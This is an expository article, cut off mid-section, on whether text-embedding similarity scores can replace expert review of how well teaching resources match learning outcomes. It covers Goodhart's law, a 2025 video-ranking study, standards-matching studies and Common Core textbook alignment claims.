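# Text-embedding similarity as a substitute for expert alignment review, and how it fails when resources are written to match the outcome wording

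## What alignment review checks and what a similarity score measures

Alignment review checks whether a teaching resource, such as a textbook chapter, a video or a set of notes, teaches what its course wants students to learn. It is unrelated to the alignment of AI systems with human values. Subject experts compare the resource with a list of outcomes, which takes time and money, and language models now produce teaching material much faster than experts can read it. Since 2025, researchers have proposed using a similarity score for a large part of the check. A program compares the resource with a reference text, such as the outcome statement or a resource that experts have already accepted, and returns a number for how close the two are in meaning. The score agrees with experts reasonably often when the people writing the resources were not trying to raise it. Writers who know about the score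 and benefit from a high one can change a resource's wording without changing what it teaches, and the score may then no longer agree with experts.

### Outcomes, and what reviewers look for

An intended learning outcome states what a learner should know or be able to do after using a resource. These outcomes are central to constructive alignment, an approach to course design that John Biggs described in *Enhancing teaching through constructive alignment* (1996). The teacher writes the outcomes first, then chooses activities and assessments that require students to do what the outcomes describe. The approach is called "constructive" because it holds that learners build knowledge through their own activity.

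Alignment depends mostly on the outcome's verb. One sample outcome from Biggs, in *Constructive alignment in university teaching*, asks students to solve a classroom discipline problem by applying a theory of motivation. A case study in which students have to use the theory fits that outcome, but a page that explains the theory, however clearly, does not, because students don't solve a problem. Biggs ranks verbs by how much they demand, from "describe" and "list" at the bottom, through "explain" and "analyze", to "hypothesize" and "apply to unseen domains or problems" at the top. Biggs argues that recognising an application in a new context counts as understanding the material, but paraphrasing it does not. As a caution about marking, the 1996 paper describes a student in an ancient history class who was asked to compare the reigns of two pharaohs and simply listed the life history of each.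 She got the highest mark in the class without answering the question, because the marking scheme counted points and she had made many.

A reviewer needs to check whether a resource covers every outcome, whether it is as demanding as the outcomes, whether it is correct, and whether it includes unrelated material. The most detailed rules for coverage and demand come from Norman Webb, an education researcher at the University of Wisconsin, who wrote them for comparing tests with curriculum standards. *Webb Alignment Criteria* requires at least six test items for each standard, items on at least half of the objectives within it, and a reasonably even spread among the objectives that have items. At least half of the items must also be at or above the level of the objective they address, on a four-step scale from recall to extended thinking. Reviewers can ask the same questions about a video or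 a chapter, although the numerical thresholds don't apply. A review form from the US National Science Foundation covers correctness and unrelated material. The *MSTe Implementation and Resource Guide* reprints it alongside Project 2061's *Identifying Curriculum Materials for Science Literacy* (1996). Reviewers use the form to judge whether the science is accurate, and they give the lowest content rating to materials that omit much of the standards or add much that the standards do not recommend.

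A resource has to pass all of these checks. When Molavi, Moein and colleagues (2025) had experts label teaching videos for a study of embedding rankings, the experts rejected any video that missed even one outcome, however well it covered the others.

Expert alignment review takes a lot of time and labour. Project 2061, a science education programme of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, recommended four days of training to bring a reviewer to minimum competence. According to the National Research Council's *Selecting Instructional Materials* (1999), its procedure also had two teams examine each resource, give evidence for every judgement, and reconcile their differences. Even then, expert ratings can be unreliable. Webb (1997), in *Criteria for Alignment of Expectations and Assessments in Mathematics and Science Education*, reports that national committees in a large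 international study gave unstable ratings when the same members repeated the exercise two years later. Teachers in that study were more likely to call a test question aligned if it looked like the exercises they already used, so human reviewers respond to surface form too. HumRRO, an American research organisation that works on educational testing, also cites fatigue, since matching a bank of test items to a set of standards can take thousands of comparisons. It proposes using text similarity to narrow the candidates, not to replace the experts' judgement.

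### From text to score

A text embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that a trained model assigns to a text. The model splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), computes a vector for each token in context, and combines these vectors into one, often by taking their mean. *Natural Language Processing for Aligning Readings with Learning Objectives* (Yasmin, Firoozi and Adabdokht, 2026) used a model of this type to match research abstracts to 13 learning objectives in dentistry. The model gives every text 768 numbers, whether the text is a one-line objective or a full abstract.

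The numbers have no meaning individually. Developers train the model to place texts near each other when they belong together in the training data. Developers tuned the dentistry model on search queries and the passages that answer them, so a resource near an outcome is roughly one that would be a good search result for it. This is related to whether the resource would teach the outcome, but not the same.

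To compare two texts, a program takes the cosine of the angle between their vectors A and B:

cos(A, B) = (A · B) / (|A| |B|)

Cosine similarity multiplies two vectors entry by entry, adds up the products, and divides the sum by the product of the vectors' lengths, so only their direction affects the score. The score is 1 when the vectors point the same way and can in principle fall to −1, though for text it mostly stays above 0. *Focusing on Students, not Machines* (2025), a paper on automated grading, adds that cosine similarity tracks meaning only if developers trained the model with that measure in mind.

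No single cosine value counts as high for every model and kind of text. *An Evaluation of the Pedagogical Soundness and Usability of AI-Generated Lesson Plans* (2025) compares the objectives in lesson plans with official physics standards and counts anything above 0.35 as strong alignment. Yasmin and colleagues had to set their threshold at 0.90 because the median cosine for each objective under their model was already between 0.86 and 0.91. Scores from one model can be used to rank resources, but a score alone is not enough to establish that a resource is aligned unless someone has checked the cut-off against expert labels for that model and that kind of text.

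Embedding models accept a limited length of text and cut off whatever exceeds it, so Molavi and colleagues split each video transcript into segments, embedded the segments separately and averaged the vectors. The average covers the whole transcript, but it discards the order of the segments and weights them equally, so a reading of the syllabus counts as much as a worked proof.

### What one added segment does

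A small example shows why the equal weighting is a weakness. In a two-dimensional space, the outcome statement has the vector (1, 0). A resource has four segments, each with the vector (0.50, 0.87), which has length 1 and a cosine of 0.50 with the outcome. The mean of the segments is the same vector, so the resource scores 0.50.

Now the author adds a fifth segment that only restates the outcome, with the vector (1, 0). The five vectors sum to (3.00, 3.46), which has length 4.58. Dividing by five to get the mean doesn't change the direction, so the cosine with the outcome is 3.00/4.58, or about 0.65. A second restatement raises the cosine to about 0.76.

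| Restating segments added | Sum of segment vectors | Cosine with the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2.00, 3.46) | 0.50 |
| 1 | (3.00, 3.46) | 0.65 |
| 2 | (4.00, 3.46) | 0.76 |
| 4 | (6.00, 3.46) | 0.87 |

The resource teaches nothing more in the last row than in the first.

This example assumes that the four original segments all point the same way and that a restatement has exactly the same vector as the outcome. In real resources, segments point in different directions. If the four departed from the outcome in four unrelated directions, the departures would partly average out, so the original resource would score 0.76 and one restatement would raise the score to 0.87. The gain is smaller, but adding the outcome's own vector always turns the mean towards the outcome unless the two already coincide. The size of the effect in a real embedding space, with real paraphrases and scores that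 crowd into a narrow band, has to be measured. Taking the highest segment score instead of using the mean would make the problem worse here, because a single restating segment would raise the score to 1.

### What the score cannot represent directly

Because a similarity score reduces a resource to one direction, it can rank an incomplete resource above a complete one. Suppose a course has three unrelated outcomes and the reference text weighs them equally. A resource that treats two of them equally and ignores the third has a cosine similarity of 0.82 with the reference. A resource that treats all three equally, but also includes examples and background that add a fourth direction with 1.5 times the weight of any single outcome, scores 0.76. The reviewer's rule fails the first resource for omitting an outcome and would pass the second if its examples serve the outcomes.

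A similarity score does not directly measure whether content is correct either. In *Testing the Validity of Embedding-Based Similarity and Clustering for Handwritten Physics Solutions*, Tauschhuber and Kortemeyer (2026) transcribed 992 solutions from a thermodynamics exam in five ways, embedded them with nine methods, and found that solutions with similar embeddings had earned similar marks only to a modest degree. Two solutions can read alike but differ in a crucial sign or unit, and two correct solutions can look quite different because they take different routes. The study tested student answers rather than teaching resources, but a similarity score would presumably also miss a flipped sign in a worked example.

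The evidence on negation is thinner. Yasmin and colleagues ran a second model over their pairs of objective and abstract, one trained to classify whether one text supports another, contradicts it or does neither. Among pairs with a cosine of 0.90 or more, it labelled 16.8% neutral and 6.1% contradictory. Those labels are somewhat doubtful, because the objectives name skills and it is not obvious what it would mean for a research abstract to contradict a skill. The model's labels also matched those of the study's dentistry expert on only 63% of 49 pairs. The expert's own labels are stronger evidence, though the sample is small. Of the 31 pairs in that sample with a cosine of 0.90 or more, the expert judged 12 not aligned.

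Level of demand may be the hardest of the four to judge from wording. "Describe how a vaccine works" and "design a trial of a vaccine" differ in demand but share a topic and most of their vocabulary. Even a program that gave extra weight to verbs would struggle because, as Webb points out, "explain" or "interpret" can sit at different levels depending on what is being explained or interpreted. Tauschhuber and Kortemeyer suspect, based on an experiment with synthetic problems, that embeddings sort physics solutions much as novices do, more by surface features than by underlying concepts.

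The score still has some value for ordinary material. Writers who take care to cover every outcome also tend to get their facts right and use the words of the subject, so the wording carries information about all four properties. In constructive alignment, Biggs tells teachers to use the same verb in the outcome, the activity and the assessment, so good design naturally produces shared wording, although matching the wording takes much less effort than designing the material well.

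### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, said that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it "for control purposes". Thomas and Uminsky (2020) recount in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* that central banks had targeted quantities with a stable relationship to inflation, and that in most cases the relationship then broke down. Most people know Goodhart's law in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

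*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four kinds of failure that the law covers. In the paper, a regulator cares about a goal G but can see only a proxy M, and accepts anything with M above some threshold. For alignment review, G is how well a resource teaches its outcomes, M is the similarity score, and the regulator is the school or platform that picks resources.

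Regressional Goodhart can occur even when nobody changes their behaviour. The proxy equals the goal plus noise, so choosing the highest M also selects for noise that raises the score. If a platform ranks a thousand honest lecture transcripts, the top one is probably good, but it probably also happens to share some phrasing with the reference text. If quality and noise are independent, follow bell curves and vary equally, a resource that scores two points above average is on average only one point above average in quality. The top scorer is still the best choice under these assumptions, but *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that proxy and goal become negatively correlated among the top scores if extreme errors are common enough compared with extreme quality.

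In the extremal variant, selecting for high scores favors texts for which the usual relationship between score and alignment no longer holds. Ordinary lessons contain examples, exercises and asides, which keep their vectors some distance from the outcome statement's vector. A text with a cosine of 0.99 is probably a paraphrase of the outcome statement rather than an exceptionally good lesson, and a validation set of ordinary lessons contains no such texts.

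Causal Goodhart occurs when the regulator acts on a correlation and breaks it. A platform might notice that well-aligned resources usually open each unit by stating its outcomes, because careful authors do both, and so add a template that inserts the outcomes into every unit. All the scores rise although the teaching hasn't changed, and the scores are now less useful for distinguishing careful authors from careless ones. This can happen without anyone trying to cheat. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a parallel from language model training, where longer answers may tend to be better because informative answers run long, but selecting for length does not make answers more informative.

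Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with its own goals. For example, a publisher learns that a school district shortlists resources by similarity score, and pays an editor to work the outcome statements into every chapter. The publisher's edit can be word for word the same as the platform's template, but unlike the platform, the publisher will check the new scores and edit again. Manheim and Garrabrant put both Campbell's law and the "cobra effect" in this category. Campbell's law holds that the more an indicator is used in decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it. The cobra effect is named after a perhaps legendary colonial bounty on dead cobras that led people to breed them.

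A validation study on ordinary resources can measure the regressional error well. It provides very little evidence about the other three variants, which arise when someone selects harder than the study did, intervenes, or responds to the score.

### Three kinds of text

How well a validation result applies to other text depends largely on how that text was produced. Good-faith text is written by someone who was not trying to raise the score. It may well repeat the outcome, since teachers often say what a lesson is for. Strategic text is readable text that a person or a language model has worded to raise the score, as the publisher's editor does. Optimised text comes from a search procedure that keeps whatever scores highest, and it need not make sense to a reader.

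Automated essay scoring roughly illustrates the difference, although the scorers counted features such as sentence length and vocabulary and did not use embeddings. Thomas and Uminsky describe computer-generated gibberish, full of sophisticated words, that earned good scores. They also describe readable essays by students in mainland China that the software rated higher than expert graders did, possibly because the students had memorised passages to drop in. If a person still looks at each resource, they will notice nonsense at a glance, so the greater worry for alignment review is a resource written to score well that reads well, mentions every outcome and may even teach some of them.

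The distinction between writing in good faith and writing to raise the score is not always clear. A language model may repeat an outcome statement's phrasing simply because the statement is in its prompt, which increases the score even though nobody intended it.

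## A 2025 study that ranked teaching resources by embedding similarity

The most direct evidence that a similarity score can replace part of a reviewer's work comes from Molavi and colleagues at the Leibniz Information Centre for Science and Technology in Germany and the University of Amsterdam. They ranked YouTube videos, then texts that language models had written, and finally tested whether people learned more from the higher-ranked texts. They released the study in December 2025 and presented it in 2026 at LAK, a learning analytics conference. The conference version, *Embedding-Based Rankings of Educational Resources based on Learning Outcome Alignment* (Molavi Hajiagha, Moein and colleagues, 2026), reports the same results.

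### Ranking YouTube videos

The researchers chose 53 topics from eight subjects, including Python programming, machine learning, first aid and time management. They searched YouTube for each topic title and kept the top 20 results that were in English and had subtitles, at most 1,060 videos in total. Two experts per topic, each with at least five years of relevant teaching experience, accepted or rejected each video.

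A program then used the transcript of one accepted video as the reference text and ranked the other videos on that topic by their cosine similarity to it. Molavi and colleagues did this with eight embedding models and used YouTube's search order as a baseline. Precision@3 in the table is the share of the top three videos that the experts had accepted, and Precision@5 is the same for the top five.

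| Ranking | Pairwise ranking accuracy | Precision@3 | Precision@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voyage (voyage-large-2-instruct) | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Google gemini-1.0 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| BAAI bge-small | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-ada-002 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| BAAI bge-large | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
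| DistilBERT | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| YouTube's search order | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.51 |

Voyage did significantly better than every other ranking except Gemini's. The small BAAI model beat the large one, so size was a poor guide to quality. DistilBERT, an older model included as a traditional baseline, barely improved on YouTube's ranking.

The comparison with YouTube slightly favors the embedding models. YouTube used only a search query and its data on viewers, while the embedding models used a video that experts had already approved. So the result shows that one good video helps in finding others, which is useful to a teacher who has one. A stricter baseline would have counted the words each transcript shares with the approved transcript, to show how much the embeddings add beyond shared vocabulary.

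Voyage's 0.79 is also the best of eight results on the same 53 topics, and the best of several results tends to be partly due to chance. However, its lead over most of the other models is too large for chance to explain much of it, and the later test on generated texts used new material.

### What "79% accuracy" means

Molavi and colleagues summarise the result as "79% accuracy in detecting alignment". A reader could easily take this to mean that the program classified 79% of the videos correctly, but it didn't classify any. The figure is pairwise ranking accuracy:

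accuracy = (accepted-rejected pairs with the accepted video ranked higher) / (all accepted-rejected pairs)

Suppose a topic has four videos. The experts accept A and B and reject C and D, and the score ranks them A, C, B, D.

| Pair | Accepted video ranked higher? |
|---|---|
| A and C | yes |
| A and D | yes |
| B and C | no |
| B and D | yes |

Three of the four pairs are in the right order, so the accuracy is 0.75. Suppose a school wants two videos and takes the top two, A and C. It has accepted one video that the experts rejected and passed over one that they accepted, so it has classified only two of the four videos correctly, an accuracy of 0.5. Taking only the first video would have classified three of the four correctly, but the ranking doesn't show where to cut.

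The 0.79 can also be read as the chance that a randomly chosen accepted video outranks a randomly chosen rejected one on the same topic. Because videos are compared only within a topic, the accuracy would not fall even if every Python video, good or bad, scored above every first-aid video. The figure therefore doesn't support using one pass mark for all topics. Precision@3 is closer to what a teacher would notice. With Voyage, the experts had rejected nearly one in three of the videos in the top three.

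Accuracy also varied a good deal from topic to topic, with a standard deviation of 0.14 for Voyage. If Voyage's accuracy roughly follows a bell curve, it was below 0.65 for about one in six topics.

Molavi and colleagues don't break the 79% result down by why the experts rejected a video. The experts rejected some videos as irrelevant, others because they left out an outcome, and others because they covered unrelated matter. An irrelevant video is easy to spot from its vocabulary, but one that covers four outcomes out of five is much harder to spot. If half the pairs contained an irrelevant video and the score ordered all of those correctly, it would need to get only 58% of the remaining pairs right to reach 79% overall, which is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The real mix may be much more favourable. The paper also doesn't report how often the two experts agreed, so it is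 hard to say how much better a perfect score could have done.

### An accepted video as the reference text

Molavi and colleagues investigated whether embeddings can reveal how well a resource fits its intended learning outcomes, but their program never compared a resource with an outcome statement. They explain that they couldn't always identify the teachers' intended outcomes, so they used accepted videos as proxies. They argue that this resembles a common situation in which a teacher has found one suitable resource and wants more like it.

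This choice changes what the score measures. Two lessons on the same topic can share running examples, level of detail and speaking style as well as outcomes, so a lesson that teaches every outcome through an unfamiliar example might score lower than a weaker lesson that follows the reference closely. But an accepted lesson may well be the better reference text, because it contains explanations and worked problems that an outcome statement lacks, and a resource needs a similar mix of material to score well against it. A tool that compares resources with outcome statements would need its own validation, because the 0.79 does not carry over to it.

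The choice of reference text also affects how an author could raise a resource's score. Courses usually publish their outcomes, so an author can copy the wording. If the reference is an accepted transcript, copying the outcomes helps only as far as the transcript resembles them. An author who knew which video served as the reference could paraphrase it instead. A full and careful paraphrase of a good lesson is probably also a decent lesson, but a text that uses the lesson's terms without its explanations is not.

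### Texts that language models wrote to the outcomes

For the second part of the study, the same experts wrote learning outcomes for 22 topics in Python programming and machine learning, working from a video they had accepted. Molavi and colleagues then prompted six language models, three from OpenAI and three from Google, to write resources that addressed those outcomes. Each model wrote two texts per topic, for a total of 264. One was brief, for learners who want little detail, and the other was for people with cognitive impairments, with short sentences, step-by-step explanations and practical examples.

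The two experts judged the texts together and accepted a text only if both found it useful and suitable. It had to cover every outcome, contain no errors and avoid unrelated topics. They accepted 125 of the 264 texts, or 47%. Voyage then ranked the six texts of each type on each topic by their similarity to an accepted video picked at random from the first part of the study.

| Type of text | Subject | Texts | Accepted | Pairwise ranking accuracy |
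|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | Python programming | 60 | 27 | 0.85 |
| Brief | Machine learning | 72 | 32 | 0.80 |
| For cognitive impairments | Python programming | 60 | 27 | 0.80 |
| For cognitive impairments | Machine learning | 72 | 39 | 0.83 |

The study gives the overall accuracy as 0.83, although the four figures in the table average 0.82.

This is the closest the study comes to testing text written to match a criterion, and the result counts in the score's favour. All six models had the outcomes in their prompts and could repeat the wording freely. If exposure to the outcomes were enough to make the score useless, accuracy should have dropped towards 50%, but it stayed about the same as for the videos. The task was not trivial, since experts rejected more than half of the texts even though the prompts specified exactly what to cover. The score still tended to rank the rejected texts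 below the accepted ones.

Two features of the study limit what this result shows. First, the models were asked to teach the outcomes, not to score well, and they had no access to the reference video or feedback from Voyage. Second, all six texts on a topic came from similar prompts, so any advantage from the outcome wording was probably similar for all of them and would largely cancel out in the ranking. The data did not include the harder case, in which a text worded to raise its score is ranked against an honest one.

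The test was also fairly small. Six texts can form at most nine accepted-rejected pairs, so the 44 rankings contained at most 396 pairs, many of them sharing a text. The test also had no baseline. The older of the six language models may have written worse and shorter texts, in which case ranking by length might have done reasonably well too. But every model produced both accepted and rejected texts, so ranking by model alone would have made mistakes.

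### Whether learners did better

Agreement with experts is useful only if their judgement is related to learning. To test this more directly, Molavi and colleagues randomly picked 12 topics, six from each subject, and took the three brief texts that Voyage had ranked highest for each. They recruited 360 people online, none with programming or IT experience, and randomly assigned each person to a text ranked first, second or third. Ten people studied each text for ten minutes and then answered one multiple-choice question that the experts had written about the topic's key concepts.

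The analysis ranked all 360 results from worst to best and compared each group's mean rank. A higher mean rank means better answers.

| Text studied | Learners | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked first | 120 | 203.0 |
| Ranked second | 120 | 180.5 |
| Ranked third | 120 | 158.0 |

The groups differed significantly overall (Kruskal-Wallis H = 15.39, p < .001). In pairwise comparisons, only the difference between first and third was significant. The other two comparisons each had p = .049, above the threshold of .017 after correcting for three comparisons.

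Mean ranks are hard to interpret, but a little arithmetic helps if each answer was marked simply right or wrong. All the wrong answers then tie, and so do all the right ones. With W wrong answers and C right ones, the wrong answers share the average position (W + 1)/2, and the right answers share W + (C + 1)/2. The distance between these is (W + C)/2, which for 360 people is 180. A group with a proportion p of right answers therefore has the mean rank

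(W + 1)/2 + 180p

Neighbouring groups differ by 22.5 in mean rank. Dividing by 180 gives a difference of 12.5 percentage points in the share of right answers, so the first and third groups differ by 25 points. The mean ranks fit 85, 70 and 55 right answers out of 120, and they fit 65, 50 and 35 equally well. Both sets of counts also reproduce the reported H of 15.39, so the answers were very likely marked as either right or wrong.

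A gap of 25 points is large for texts that all came from the top half of a ranking, and it is the study's best evidence that the score tracks something that matters to learners. But the experiment compared only 36 texts, and a ranking method has to be judged across texts as well as people. The analysis pooled learners across topics and treated their answers as 360 independent results, although groups of ten had read the same text. Differences in question difficulty can't explain the gap, because every topic contributed ten learners to each group. A few unusually good or bad texts could explain part of it. If such differences between texts accounted for a tenth of the variation in answers, the effective sample would shrink by nearly half and the overall p-value would rise to about .02. If they accounted for a fifth, it would be about .06. Nobody has published the real share, but comparing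 the groups topic by topic would better show how consistent the effect is.

One multiple-choice question after ten minutes is also a narrow measure of learning. It can show whether a reader picked up a key concept, but it can hardly cover a whole list of outcomes, and it is a poor test of outcomes that require students to build or apply something. Molavi Hajiagha and colleagues acknowledge the short exposure and the single question, and call their results "an initial demonstration rather than a conclusive evaluation".

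### Matching standards and test items

Other researchers have used embeddings for related matching tasks, and their results suggest which parts of alignment review a similarity score can do easily. In *An Application of Text Embeddings to Support Alignment of Educational Content Standards*, Butterfuss and Doran (2024) used embeddings to match about 4,800 science standards from some 30 US states to their counterparts in the standards of the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a national test. There were more than 200,000 possible pairs, and groups of three experts had already made the matches by hand.

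Four freely available embedding models ranked the 33 to 49 NAEP standards in each grade by their similarity to each state standard. Depending on the model and the grade, the experts' match came first 52% to 64% of the time and was among the top five 89% to 97% of the time. Random ordering would have put it in the top five 10% to 15% of the time. The models did best where the experts all judged the match complete, and somewhat worse where the experts disagreed or found only a partial match.

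These figures imply a pairwise ranking accuracy of roughly 0.9 or more, well above the 0.79 for videos, probably because the task is easier. Most of the wrong candidates are about a different piece of science, and both texts are short statements written in the same style. In one example, the two standards are nearly the same sentence about organisms surviving when their environment changes, and their cosine similarity is 0.92. By contrast, videos returned by the same search are mostly about the same thing, and the reviewer has to decide which of them teach it properly.

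The experts found no NAEP counterpart for about 13% of the state standards, but a ranking always puts something first. Butterfuss and Doran, like HumRRO, where they work, leave the decision to experts, who look at the top five results and keep reading if none of them fits. *An NLP Crosswalk Between the Common Core State Standards and NAEP* (2024), which uses natural language processing (NLP) to compare two sets of standards, also presents the method as an aid to expert judgement.

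Performance looks weaker when the program has to match teaching material to a list of curriculum topics. *Automatic Classification of Pedagogical Materials against CS Curriculum Guidelines* (2026) used language models to suggest which entries in a set of computing guidelines a course's materials cover. The top 20 suggestions included 47% of the entries the instructors had chosen. The researchers consider this a conservative estimate because the instructors had made some mistakes and some materials contained little text.

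Similarity scores can also be wrong when outcome statements are short. In *Facilitating learning outcome assessment*, Jindal, Kainulainen and colleagues (2023) asked people with relevant training to rate the similarity of pairs of course outcomes, as a university might when deciding whether to grant transfer credit. On 28 pairs from anatomy courses, the best embedding model's scores correlated at 0.87 with the human ratings. But a GPT-3 model gave 0.82 to a pair from operating systems courses that people had rated 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. One outcome was about designing and installing an operating system and the other was about configuring package repositories, so a learner could easily achieve one and not the other.

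Test items are a harder case, because the skill an item tests may have little to do with its subject matter. In *Automated Alignment of Math Items to Content Standards in Large-Scale Assessments*, Xu, Jiao and colleagues (2025) embedded 1,385 mathematics items and averaged the vectors for each of 19 skills. The cosine similarities between the skill averages ranged from 0.881 to 0.994. The researchers conclude that similarity alone may not distinguish the skills.

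Although the cosines are high, the embeddings still contain much of the information that separates one skill from another. Xu and colleagues trained a small neural network on the same embeddings, using items that people had already labelled, and it reached an F1 score of 0.847. (F1 combines the share of a model's labels that are right with the share of true cases it finds, and 1 is perfect.) The best model that they fine-tuned on the items themselves reached 0.869. Plain cosine loses the relevant differences because it weights every direction equally, while a trained classifier learns from the labels which directions matter.

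A companion study of reading and writing items, *Text-Based Approaches to Item Alignment to Content Standards* (Fu, Jiao and colleagues, 2025), found a much bigger difference on held-out items from the test used for training. Fine-tuned small language models identified the skill with F1 scores from 0.943 to 1.000, while the best classifier built on embeddings reached 0.829. On a second test with the same ten skills, the best embedding classifier scored 0.961, higher than 8 of the 12 fine-tuned models, some of which did much worse than on the first test. Fine-tuning can evidently beat an off-the-shelf embedding, but a near-perfect result on one test did not guarantee a good result on the next.

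Fu and colleagues also found that many items with the same label used the same question, which gave models a shortcut. For example, every item on the conventions of standard English asked which choice makes the text conform to them. With 600 training items, adding the question text raised one model's F1 score from 0.754 to 0.947. The researchers suspected that the model was memorising these templates and left the question text out of their main comparison. The item writers were not trying to mislead a classifier, but their stock phrases still indicated the label.

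Without the question text, cosine similarity distinguished some skills poorly. Inference items had an average cosine of 0.824 with inference items from the other test, and a slightly higher average, 0.827, with items from their own test that ask for the meaning of a word in context. Several of the fine-tuned models confused the same skills. This fits the earlier concern about level of demand, since a passage about whales can be used for either kind of item and most of its words will be about whales.

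### Embeddings against panels of experts

The studies so far check embeddings against labels. Rystrøm, Burgos-Thorsen and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Text Embeddings in Stakeholder Associations*, compared them with how experts see the relations between statements in their own field. In each round, an expert arranged 20 short statements on a canvas, placing similar ones close together. For any three statements, the arrangement shows which of two is nearer to the third, and an embedding model can be used to make the same comparison. One panel of six experts arranged Danish statements about responsible AI and about the future of welfare, and another panel of six arranged descriptions of how US federal agencies use AI.

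The researchers tested 32 embedding models, and even the best ones agreed with the experts less than the experts agreed with each other. The gap was 18.2 points for welfare, 26.9 for responsible AI and 16.1 for the US agencies. A point is one hundredth of a scale on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, so each gap is about half as large when measured as the percentage of matching answers. On responsible AI, two experts gave the same answer about 82% of the time, averaged over easier and harder comparisons, and the best model matched an expert about 69% of the time.

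In the mistakes that Rystrøm and colleagues examined, the model relied on shared vocabulary and topic, while the experts looked at the problem each statement identified. The experts put a complaint about heavy central regulation close to one about how long it takes to revise the Budget Law, since both concern the same constraint on local government. The model put the first complaint closer to a statement about social inequality. For responsible AI, the model grouped statements that shared the vocabulary of AI harms, while the experts separated deliberate manipulation from biased systems and from the difficulty of checking facts.

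Part of the gap could arise because an expert sees 20 statements at once and can adjust to the set, while an embedding model gives each statement one fixed position. To check this, the researchers pooled the experts' judgements into a single layout with one fixed position per statement. That layout still beat the best models by 13.5 to 29.9 points, so better fixed positions are possible. Rank on a general leaderboard only partly predicted which model would do well. The model that agreed best with the experts overall was 14th on the Danish part of a widely used benchmark. A school choosing an embedding model should therefore test it on its own subject.

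Embedding models also disagree with non-experts. In *Aligned Machine*, Li, Groos and Bent (2026) asked 115 members of the public which of two pairs of words or images was more alike, and found that 12 common embedding models agreed with them only partly. However, single words are very different from lessons, and even the Danish policy statements are short. Neither study tested whether a text teaches anything. Together they suggest a likely explanation for the errors in the video rankings, which is that texts on the same topic use similar vocabulary, and embeddings often miss the remaining differences that experts notice.

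### Authors who know the score

None of these studies included authors who knew about the similarity score and wanted a high one. The people who made the YouTube videos may well have been trying to rank highly in YouTube's search results, but they could not have been writing for the researchers' later comparison with an accepted transcript. The state officials who wrote science standards had no reason to imitate the NAEP wording to raise a similarity score. The six language models received the outcomes but no other information about how the researchers would judge their texts.

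A rough calculation shows how much rewording resources to match the outcome could weaken the ranking. If the scores of accepted and rejected resources on a topic follow two bell curves of equal width, a pairwise ranking accuracy of 79% means that the average accepted resource scores about 1.14 standard deviations above the average rejected one. If rewording raised the scores of the rejected resources by half that gap and the other scores stayed the same, the accuracy would fall to about 66%. If it closed the whole gap, the ranking would be no better than chance. If rewording raised every score by the same amount, the accuracy would stay at 79%, but any fixed pass mark would let more bad resources through.

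The outcome depends on who rewords their resources and how much that raises their scores. Writers of weak resources have more to gain, and rewording takes them less work than adding the missing lesson. Writers of good resources may already use most of the wording that raises the score, so they would have less room to improve. Both points suggest that the gap would narrow, but not by how much. An experiment could measure this using the data that Molavi and colleagues already have. Writers would receive the rejected resources and the reference text, with instructions to raise the score without teaching anything new. Experts who didn't know which versions had been changed would then review them again, and the researchers would recalculate the accuracy.

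## Textbooks sold as aligned to the Common Core standards

Textbook publishers in the United States have had a commercial reason to match a published criterion since 2010, when organisations of state governors and state school chiefs released the Common Core State Standards. The standards list what students should master in mathematics and English in each grade, and more than 40 states adopted them. Herold and Molnar (2014) reported in *Research Questions Common-Core Claims by Publishers* that many publishers in a $9 billion annual market soon advertised their books as "common-core aligned". Printing that on a cover is far cheaper and quicker than rewriting a book.

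The studies of these books show what sellers did when buyers wanted alignment, and what reviewers can find by going through the pages. None of the studies computed an embedding score, so they can't show whether such a score would have been wrong.

### Coding a book by topic and cognitive demand

To check a publisher's claim of alignment, researchers have to describe the book and the standards in the same terms. A widely used method, the Surveys of Enacted Curriculum, does this with a grid whose rows are topics, such as adding fractions, and whose columns are levels of cognitive demand. The levels range from memorising facts and carrying out procedures, through demonstrating understanding, to proving conjectures and solving unfamiliar problems. Coders assign the content of the book and the standards to cells, then calculate the share of each document's content in every cell.

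The usual alignment index runs from 0 to 1. *The Validity of Measures of Alignment with State Standards* describes its use for comparing teachers' lessons with standards, and it works the same way for books. If b is the book's share in a cell and s is the standards' share, then

index = sum over all cells of the smaller of b and s

A made-up example with five cells shows what the index rewards.

| Topic and demand | Standards | Textbook | Overlap |
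|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, procedures | 30% | 20% | 20% |
| Fractions, understanding | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| Multiplication, procedures | 30% | 60% | 30% |
| Multiplication, understanding | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Geometry, memorisation | 0% | 10% | 0% |

The overlaps add up to 60%, so the index is 0.60. A looser measure is the share of the standards' content that appears anywhere in the book, regardless of proportions, which is 70% here. The reverse measure, the share of the book's content that appears anywhere in the standards, is 90%. A publisher could truthfully advertise the 90%, even though the book never helps students understand fractions.

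Coding a whole textbook is slow, but Polikoff, Zhou and Campbell (2015) found in *Methodological Choices in the Content Analysis of Textbooks* that coding every fifth item gives nearly the same result and is just as reliable. In *Assessing the Alignment with the Common Core*, Zhang, Houang and Schmidt (2016) coded books lesson by lesson and compared them with a graph of the standards, so they could examine coherence as well as content.

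### Fourth-grade mathematics books in Florida

Morgan Polikoff, an education researcher at the University of Southern California, applied the grid to seven fourth-grade mathematics textbooks from Florida classrooms. Publishers sold three as Common Core editions. Three were earlier versions of the same books, and the seventh, from the Saxon series, was not written for any particular standards.

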